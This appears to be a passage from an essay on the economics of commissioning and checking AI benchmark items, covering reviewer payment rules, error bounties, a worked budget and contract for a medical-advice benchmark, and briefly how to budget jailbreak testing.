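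Two checkers answered most of the questions, and the researchers discarded about 5 percent overall. Each checker earned $0.75 per pair of questions, so two checks added $0.75 to the $1.75 cost of writing a question. Checking took about 30 percent of the combined budget, even for short reading questions.

A buyer can save money by sending only disagreements to a second expert. In the same 100 items with 10 faulty answers, suppose a solver gets 80 percent of the sound items right and never makes the writer's mistake. The solver agrees with the reference answer on 72 items and disagrees on 28, including all 10 faulty ones. At $100 per attempt, solving every item once and those 28 twice costs $12,800, instead of $20,000 for solving everything twice. The saving is smaller for multiple-choice items, where a solver can match a wrong reference answer by luck.

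Contests are another way to recruit solvers. In March 2025 Epoch AI held one on FrontierMath that guaranteed each participant $150 and offered a $10,000 prize pool. About 40 people, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to work on 23 problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. They could search the internet but not use generative AI. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and 8 of the 23 (35 percent) were solved by at least one team.

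Epoch AI wanted the contest to measure human performance, and it would have been an expensive way to check answers. Participants were paid at most about $16,000, or $2,000 for each problem that a team's answer confirmed. The other 15 could have been faulty, too hard, or outside the teams' expertise. The prizes also gave teams no reason to report a suspicious problem, because they earned points only for correct answers.

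Some of the contest's rules are still useful for paid solvers. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each of five areas in which they solved at least one problem. The extra points encouraged teams to try more than their favourite subject. Epoch AI also dropped a problem because its author was taking part. A buyer who wants to find errors could keep these rules, pay solvers for their time, and give points for a well-documented objection as well as for a correct answer.

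### Double or Nothing

Reviewers who are unsure may guess if they earn nothing by admitting doubt. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip such questions. The buyer hides G questions with known answers among the rest and chooses a threshold T, the confidence above which people should answer. The payment is

m + (M − m) · T^G · a₁ · a₂ · … · a_G.

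M is the largest possible payment and m is the smallest. For each question with a known answer, a is 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer.

With three known questions, a threshold of 50 percent and a maximum of 80 cents, the worker starts with 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles the reward, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who is 60 percent sure of an answer multiplies their expected reward by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) by giving it. A worker who is only 40 percent sure would multiply it by 0.8, so they would do better to skip the question.

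Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only rule that both gives people the right incentive to answer or skip and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted known question wrong. It also pays little for guessing. In the example above, someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents if the buyer added up a reward for each correct answer.

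They tested the rule on nine tasks involving images, text and speech, with 35 workers in each version of each task. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors in the answers they gave. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the error rate was usually lower than under ordinary payment, often by half or more. The total cost was similar or lower. But workers in the ordinary version couldn't skip questions, so being able to skip may itself explain part of the improvement.

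Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because participants saw the rule only briefly and had little money at stake. They also assume that workers care only about average earnings, which is reasonable for someone who does dozens of tiny tasks a day but less so for a specialist who reviews five items a week. A specialist who is 90 percent sure of each of three known items still has a 27 percent chance of losing everything, and the mistake may be in the buyer's "known" answer.

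For experts, the rule works better as a small bonus on top of hourly pay. With a threshold of 80 percent and a maximum of $80, the bonus for three known items starts at $41 and grows by 25 percent with each correct verdict. The buyer can send skipped items to someone else, and several skips on the same item are a sign that it is difficult or unclear.

### Paying reviewers to agree

A buyer with no known answers could compare reviewers with one another. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. If everyone else is honest, the payments can make honesty the best choice. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that many versions require the buyer to know in advance how likely each report is, and that dishonest strategies may pay as well as honesty or better.

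The simplest dishonest strategy is for everyone to approve everything. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran online games with more than 3,000 participants to test whether people would find such strategies. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims matched. Under one rule, honest players could expect $0.91 each, but players who all named the same sweet every time would earn $1.20 or $1.50 each.

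When this kind of collusion paid better, most players settled on it, although they could communicate only by seeing earlier claims. When the rules made it unstable or less profitable, players stopped colluding in that way but still did not report honestly. Most people were honest when their pay didn't depend on matching others. Honesty took no effort in this game, whereas an honest review may take an hour, so reviewers would have even more reason to collude.

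*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why better payment formulas don't solve the problem. Reviewers can agree by judging an item on features that are easy to see, such as its length or formatting, instead of its quality. For example, reviewers of test questions might approve every question with tidy notation and a long solution. A payment rule based only on their reports can't distinguish this from agreement about quality.

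Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having a trusted expert check a random share of the items. A reviewer's pay depends on agreement with the expert for those items and is fixed for the rest. This needs fewer expert checks than combining them with any of the peer-prediction rules they examined, because each reviewer can ignore what the others do. They report that a similar system worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

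Honest reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake, which is more likely if they all ask the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to the problem of crowd workers who cheat with language models, but a buyer of expert reviews usually has a trusted expert available and can avoid the problem. Agreement between reviewers is still worth recording, as long as nobody's pay depends on it.

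### AI-assisted review

A buyer can use a model more openly, as an extra solver. If the model answers 90 percent of sound items correctly, its answer will differ from the reference answer on 9 of the 90 sound items in the example and normally on all 10 faulty ones. An expert then has to examine 19 items instead of 100.

Using a model's objections to find faulty items works badly if the buyer selected the items because models failed them. A model similar to the ones used for selection will disagree with nearly every reference answer, so its objections are little help in identifying the faulty items. The buyer needs a clearly stronger model or a human solver. The buyer should also avoid any model that the writers used for drafting, since it may repeat the mistakes it made in the drafts.

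Human reviewers may defer too much to the model. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident but no faster. They adopted the suggestions so often that their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate models, some scores rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

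The tasks were subjective, and people may resist a wrong suggestion more easily in mathematics. Still, if a reviewer accepts a model's incorrect "correction", similar models get credit for the same mistake. Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the model's, and the buyer can include a few objections that it knows to be wrong, to catch reviewers who accept every objection without checking it.

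### Error bounties

Some errors will get past every check, and an error bounty can pay outsiders to report them after the collection is complete. The reward has to match how people find errors. In the earlier example, someone who searches from scratch needs about $1,430 per error, and more as fewer errors remain. A researcher who notices a wrong answer while studying a model's results needs only enough to cover the time spent writing a report, perhaps $100 to $200.

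Large rewards also make planted errors profitable. A writer could submit a faulty item and have a friend report the mistake for the bounty. If the bounty is $500 and the writer forfeits a held-back fee of $218, the two still make $282. Keeping the bounty below the held-back fee removes this profit, but only if the buyer still holds that fee when the error is reported. It is therefore safer to offer a modest bounty and to pay by the hour when the buyer wants someone to search for errors systematically.

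The rules of an error bounty should state the reward and explain what counts as an error. The bounty for Humanity's Last Exam did not state the amount. A wrong reference answer or a second defensible answer should qualify, but a misprint that changes nothing should not. Reporters should have to supply a source, a calculation or a counterexample, to discourage large numbers of AI-generated objections. The question's writer should be able to reply, and someone with no stake in the reward should decide.

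An open bounty is impractical for a private benchmark because outsiders would have to read the items to find errors. The owner can instead pay a few experts by the hour to recheck a random sample each year, starting with items that several new models answer in the same unexpected way.

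## A worked scheme, from budget to contract

A hypothetical non-profit institute wants to test whether chatbots give safe medical advice. It has $300,000 and needs 240 valid items, 10 in each of 24 cells. It pays physicians $150 for each item they draft and another $350 if the draft passes two independent checks. The institute expects to accept 60 percent of drafts, so it needs 400.

### The budget

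| Expense | If 60% of drafts pass | Cost | If 40% pass | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Fees on delivery | 400 × $150 | $60,000 | 600 × $150 | $90,000 |
| Fees on acceptance | 240 × $350 | $84,000 | 240 × $350 | $84,000 |
| Two checks per draft | 800 × $90 | $72,000 | 1,200 × $90 | $108,000 |
| Gap bounties | | $24,000 | | $24,000 |
| Audit and error bounty | | $20,000 | | $20,000 |
| Coordination | | $40,000 | | $40,000 |
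| Total | | $300,000 | | $366,000 |
| Per valid item | | $1,250 | | $1,525 |

A writer can expect $360 per draft, which is the $150 delivery fee plus a 60 percent chance of $350. The delivery fee reduces how much a writer loses to bad luck. Someone who writes ten drafts has about a 5 percent chance of getting three or fewer accepted. With three acceptances, they would earn $2,550 instead of the expected $3,600. If the institute paid only on acceptance, at $600 per item, they would earn $1,800.

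For an acceptance rate a, the cost per valid item is

$700 + $330 / a.

The $330 covers delivery and two checks for one draft. The $700 is the acceptance fee plus each item's share of the gap bounties, audit and coordination. The loss in the 40 percent case is probably greater than the extra $66,000, because a writer's expected pay also falls, to $290 per draft, and some writers will leave. To bring expected pay back to $360, the institute would have to pay $525 on acceptance, for a total of $408,000. If the institute can't spend more than $300,000 and keeps the original fees, it will get about 183 items, or seven or eight per cell.

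Acceptance rates can fall much lower when the buyer selects for difficulty. OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidates, or one in 29, for a benchmark of conversations between clinicians and chatbots, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). OpenAI drew many of the candidates from physicians' everyday use of ChatGPT, which was probably much cheaper than commissioning them. At the institute's fees, the same acceptance rate would mean a cost of more than $10,000 per surviving item, so the institute should pay for valid items and accept that models will pass some of them.

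### Writing the specification

The institute divides medicine into 12 fields and each field into two kinds of harm. A chatbot can recommend something dangerous, such as ibuprofen for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. It can also leave out something the patient needs, for instance by suggesting a painkiller for a sudden, severe headache without telling the patient to get emergency help.

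The second kind is easy to neglect, because writers looking for dangerous advice will search for bad recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

Their rating scale would also suit the institute. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A good answer should include actions rated 7 or higher and leave out those rated 3 or lower. Actions rated in between count as uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In the institute's scheme, the writer and the two checkers can be the three raters.

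The specification must also exclude scoring criteria that nobody can apply. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench, describes several such faults in the physician-written original. In a case about postpartum depression, where OpenAI had merged several physicians' criteria, a penalty concerning caffeine contradicted a criterion that earned points. Another case gave five points if "the response has no factually incorrect information", which one reviewer considered impossible to judge. The institute can avoid both faults by requiring each criterion to name a specific action and having one editor check each item's full list of criteria for conflicts.

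### A paid pilot, then the fees

The institute doesn't yet know how long a draft takes. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but larger job, in which 141 Chinese physicians produced 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 scoring criteria. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case and 16 for a hard one, and checking took another 2 to 4 hours.

Such cases would be far too expensive for the institute. Mercor's advertisement *Medical Expert* offered US physicians $130 to $150 an hour, plus $30 an hour for top performers. At $130 an hour, eight hours of writing costs $1,040, nearly three times the institute's $360. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost of the Chinese project at only about RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 640 per case. Given the reported hours, that is roughly $6 an hour, so it is no guide to American fees.

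The institute therefore has to ask for shorter items. If writing time is proportional to the number of criteria, an item with eight criteria takes two to four hours, and $360 comes to $84 to $169 an hour. The top of that range should attract physicians, but many would probably turn down the bottom, which is close to the $86 that Fortune gives as Mercor's advertised average for experts in all fields.

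A pilot can narrow the range. The institute commissions 48 drafts, two per cell, and asks writers to record their hours. It pays a flat $360 per draft, because unclear instructions may cause early rejections. This costs the same as the normal terms would at 60 percent acceptance. But pilot writers' pay doesn't depend on passing the checks, so the pilot may underestimate the acceptance rate. Kaur and colleagues also recommend asking pilot participants whether the pay seemed fair for the effort.

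If 29 of the 48 drafts pass, the true acceptance rate could be from about 46 to 74 percent, so the total cost could be between $275,000 and $340,000. The institute should keep some money in reserve or decide now which cells it would give up.

Suppose the pilot shows that a draft takes four hours. At $360 a draft, writers would earn $90 an hour. Matching Mercor's lower rate of $130 an hour would mean raising the acceptance fee to about $617, at an extra cost of $64,000. Cutting the criteria from eight to five or six would be cheaper.

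### Recruiting writers and releasing the work

With three writers in each field, the institute needs 36 physicians, who would average about 11 drafts each. A limit of 20 drafts per person lets the fastest writers exceed that average but stops anyone from supplying more than 5 percent of the total.

It also needs about 12 checkers, one for each field, plus a few who can cover a neighbouring field, since every draft gets two checks. At $130 to $180 an hour, $90 pays for 30 to 42 minutes, so the 800 checks will take 400 to 550 hours. Checkers should work at different hospitals from the writers whose drafts they read. Wu and colleagues did this to keep one institution's habits out of the reference answers.

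The institute opens six cells, or about 100 drafts, at a time, and writers reserve places in them. If the first batch reveals a mistake in the instructions, the institute has spent $33,000 on delivery fees and checks, compared with $132,000 if it had ordered everything at once. With a hundred results, it can also estimate the acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points, then adjust its fees or the number of items before it opens the next six cells.

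### Checking the drafts

Many drafts need small changes. Specialists made minor changes to 61 percent of the cases they reviewed for Wu and colleagues, such as adding a missing detail or an acceptable alternative treatment. In the project that Zheng and colleagues describe, most writers had up to three rounds of revision before the organisers dropped a case. The institute allows one round, and the $90 covers a second look. Its 60 percent acceptance rate includes drafts that pass after revision.

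Suppose 250 of the 400 drafts are sound. Each checker catches 70 percent of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones, and the institute accepts a draft only if both checkers approve it.

| Checks per draft | Sound drafts accepted | Faulty drafts accepted | Faulty share of accepted drafts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 238 | 45 | 16% |
| 2 | 226 | 13 or 14 | 6% |

The second check costs $36,000 and keeps out about 31 faulty items, or roughly $1,150 each, which is a little less than an item costs. The table assumes that checkers make their mistakes independently. If both trained with the same outdated guideline, they will miss the same faults and the second check will achieve less. With these error rates, the $350 held-back fee is enough to reward about $280 worth of extra care on each draft.

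### Filling empty cells and looking beyond the grid

By the third batch, some cells will be full and others nearly empty. The institute spends half of the $24,000 for gaps on higher prices for up to four slow cells. This adds $300 to the acceptance fee for each of the 40 items in those cells. A writer can then expect $540 per draft, which covers about four hours of work at $130 an hour.

Kaur and colleagues point out that people may think it unfair to earn different amounts for the same time. The institute can reduce resentment by publishing the price of every cell and letting any qualified writer apply for the higher-paying ones.

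The other $12,000 pays for eight bounties of $1,500 each, for harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot might forget an allergy the patient mentioned twenty messages earlier, which a grid of short questions would never reveal. OpenAI's safety bounty can also reward flaws outside its listed categories, but OpenAI decides on those rewards case by case.

The US military has shown that clinicians will take part in such a search. In 2024 more than 200 people, including clinicians and health care analysts, tested three popular language models for giving medical advice and summarising clinical notes. They reported over 800 possible biases and weaknesses, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The agency doesn't say how many were distinct or serious, so the institute should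 count kinds of failure as well as reports.

When a bounty hunter finds a new kind of failure, the institute can commission a few items on it from its regular writers. These would replace planned items in cells where models make few mistakes.

### Auditing the items and publishing the error rate

The institute hires physicians who have had no part in the project to audit 72 items, three from each cell. It pays them $250 per item, which covers about an hour and a half of work, so the audit costs $18,000. If they find faults in 4 items, the best estimate of the error rate is 5.6 percent, but the true rate could easily lie between 2 and 13 percent, or 5 to 32 faulty items in the full set.

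The remaining $2,000 pays for a $200 bounty on each of the first ten confirmed mistakes. To let outsiders take part, the institute publishes 80 items and keeps 160 private. Wu and colleagues, who also kept part of their benchmark private, deliberately trained models on the public cases. The models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. A large gap between a model's public and private scores is therefore a sign that it has memorised the public items.

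A published error rate means little unless readers know how the auditors reached it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of medical calculations, and they flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6 percent) as likely errors. One flagged answer applied a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar. But a flag from an AI agent is weaker evidence than a physician's verdict, and counting flags would give a different error rate than counting verdicts on the same test.

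The institute should therefore publish the number of items audited, who judged them, what counted as a fault, and the likely range of the error rate. It should also keep a dated list of corrections. Epoch AI keeps such a list for its open mathematics problems and gives a reason for each problem it removes.

### The same money in prizes

The institute could instead put the whole $300,000 into 240 prizes of $1,250. If 1,200 drafts arrive, each earns $250 on average, which pays for just under two hours' work at $130 an hour. Checking every draft twice would cost another $216,000. Without those checks, the institute would have to choose winners by looking at drafts quickly and seeing whether models fail them, which favours drafts with wrong reference answers.

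A more realistic contest would reserve $40,000 for coordination and $72,000 to check the 400 most promising drafts. That leaves $188,000 for 240 prizes of $783, and nothing for an audit. Writers would then earn an average of $157 per draft, enough to pay for 72 minutes of a physician's time.

| | Fees with checks | Contest with checks on 400 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's average pay per draft | $360 | $157 |
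| Time that buys at $130 an hour | 2 hours 46 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Cost to the institute if drafts are worse than expected | Rises, to $366,000 at 40% acceptance | Stays at $300,000 |
| Spread over the 24 cells | Writers reserve places | Depends on who enters, even with ten prizes reserved per cell |
| Audit of the finished set | Included | Not included |

Besides having a fixed cost, the contest can attract good writers whom the institute would never have thought to invite. An institute with few contacts among physicians could run a small contest first and offer contracts to the best entrants. For the main job, the fees are a better use of the money because they pay for more care on each draft and for items in unpopular cells.

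### Jailbreaks and research-level problems

The same $300,000 should be divided differently for other kinds of work.

| Spending | Medical advice | Jailbreak testing | Research-level problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay that doesn't depend on the result | $60,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay for accepted items or successful attacks | $84,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Checking | $72,000 | $40,000 | $84,000 |
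| Gap bounties | $24,000 | – | – |
| Audit and error bounty | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| Coordination | $40,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 |

Most searches for jailbreaks fail, so the buyer pays red teamers by the hour, spending $100,000 on 1,000 hours at $100 an hour. The buyer sets aside another $100,000 for two universal jailbreak bounties at $50,000 each, the rate OpenAI now offers, and $20,000 for fixed awards for partial success. If nobody claims the large bounties, the buyer can spend that money on more hours.

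The $40,000 for checking pays for 400 hours, enough to reproduce 200 reports at two hours each. Under Anthropic's rules for reporting security flaws, a report earns no reward if it lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. A similar rule would save many of the checking hours. The budget has no separate line for gaps because the whole exercise is a search for unknown methods.

Research-level problems need more work before anyone writes a full item. For its open problems, Epoch AI asks contributors for a short proposal, discusses it with them, and only then offers a paid contract. It wants problems whose solutions a program can check in under an hour on an ordinary laptop.

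A buyer who wants problems with known answers could pay $250 for each of 80 proposals and commission the best 40. The buyer would then pay each contributor $2,000 when the problem is delivered and another $1,000 when it is accepted. A smaller share of the fee depends on acceptance than in the medical scheme, because the buyer has already approved the idea and a specialist may spend weeks developing it.

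Checking each problem costs $2,100, with $1,600 going to a second specialist who spends 16 hours attempting it without seeing the solution, and $500 to a programmer who reviews the marking program. This brings the total to $7,500 per problem if all 40 pass. Unsolved problems have no solution to reproduce, so the $1,600 can go towards testing the verifier instead.

### The contract

The institute's physicians need to know these terms before they write anything:

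| Subject | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written drafts | Writers may use AI to correct their language, but must write the case and criteria themselves and keep their notes for 90 days | A model may repeat its own mistakes in the reference answer |
| Payment deadline | $150 within 7 days of delivery, and a decision on the $350 within 21 days, after which the draft counts as accepted | Writers can plan, and the institute can't avoid paying by delaying |
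| Appeal | One written reply, decided within 10 days by a physician who did not check the draft | Checkers reject some sound drafts |
| Duplicates | A near-copy of an earlier item earns no acceptance fee, and writers may not submit work they have sold elsewhere | The institute pays once for each idea |
| Credit | The institute names writers in its publication unless they decline, and they may say publicly that they took part | Recognition is part of the reward |
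| Ownership | The institute owns accepted items and may test any company's models on them, while rejected drafts return to the writer | Nobody can use rejected work for free |
| Funders | The institute names every funder and everyone who will see the answers | Writers can decide whom they want to help |
| Safe harbour | Developers promise in writing not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith | Testing for harm can look like misuse |

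Companies often have stricter rules on AI. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bars experts who produce material for AI laboratories from using a language model, even to correct their grammar. If Handshake suspects a violation, it suspends payment and may let the expert give evidence. If it concludes that the expert used AI, it pays nothing for the work or the time spent on it.

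Handshake also makes experts keep drafts and notes for 90 days. The institute should copy this rule, since notes can clear an honest writer as well as expose a dishonest one. But a ban on grammar tools could deter physicians who know local medicine well but write English as a second language. The institute should also give every accused writer the right to reply, whereas Handshake says only that it may allow a reply.

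Without deadlines and appeals, a writer has little protection against an accusation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a data worker for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, who was waiting for $20 to $30. The company suspended the worker's account and paid nothing, saying in an email that the worker had broken its policy. The worker asked for an explanation but got no proper answer. Mercor's advertisement for physicians, by contrast, promised weekly payment.

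To avoid duplicates, Handshake excludes questions from textbooks and study websites, and any that the expert wrote for another platform. The last rule also protects the test, because the other platform's client may already have trained a model on those questions.

Ownership affects who can use the test. Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the mathematics problems that OpenAI owns and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An institute that takes money from a developer should secure at least the right to test any developer's models and publish the results, and should try to keep ownership of the questions and answers.

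Safe harbour matters because, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Companies can adopt HackerOne's standard terms (2026), under which they treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, exempt testers from some terms-of-service restrictions, and support them if a third party makes a claim. HackerOne adds that a company should not withdraw this protection retroactively or decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith.

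These terms cover only systems the adopting company owns or controls. The institute doesn't own the chatbots, so its promise would not stop a developer from closing the account of a physician who asks fifty questions about overdoses. The institute needs to either get a written agreement from each developer or run the tests itself through accounts the developer has approved.

### Warning signs

The institute should look at a few figures after every batch.

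| Warning sign | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the average check falls from 35 minutes to 12 | Checkers are skimming | Plant faulty drafts, recheck 20 accepted items, and replace checkers who miss most of the faults |
| Five writers supply half of the accepted items | Few people find the fee worthwhile, or a few have learned what checkers approve | Enforce the limit of 20 drafts, recruit more writers and review the fee |
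| New items closely resemble earlier ones | Writers are reusing a template | Compare new drafts with all earlier ones, and pay no acceptance fee for copies |
| Only one model fails an item | The item exploits a quirk of that model | Test it on models from several developers, and don't count it as generally difficult |

Checks can also get faster and acceptance rise because experienced writers produce cleaner drafts. Rechecking 20 items costs $1,800 and should show whether this is the reason. The institute can also check weaker writers' work more closely. In the largest of the three groups that Zheng and colleagues describe, senior physicians examined 10 to 30 percent of each writer's cases, depending on the quality of that person's earlier work.

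Concentration is not always a fault either, since the busiest writers may also be the best. In the same project's smallest team, seven physicians wrote about 500 cases, or roughly 71 each, compared with 18 each in the largest group. But one person's misunderstanding of a guideline can then appear in dozens of items. If the institute finds an error by a busy writer, it should check that writer's other items for it.

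Near-duplicates can be useful if the buyer makes them on purpose. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose ten small changes to each case, all of which should not affect the advice, such as adding an illness to the patient's history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. Their benchmark therefore has 1,100 items but only 100 underlying cases. The institute could add similar variants, as long as it pays less for them and counts each case and its variants as one item when it measures coverage.

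Failures confined to one model usually come from how the buyer or the writers chose the items. OpenAI used its own models to judge difficulty for its clinicians' benchmark, and OpenMFM warns that this may distort comparisons with other companies' models. Zheng and colleagues screened their cases on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, which spreads the effect over three developers.
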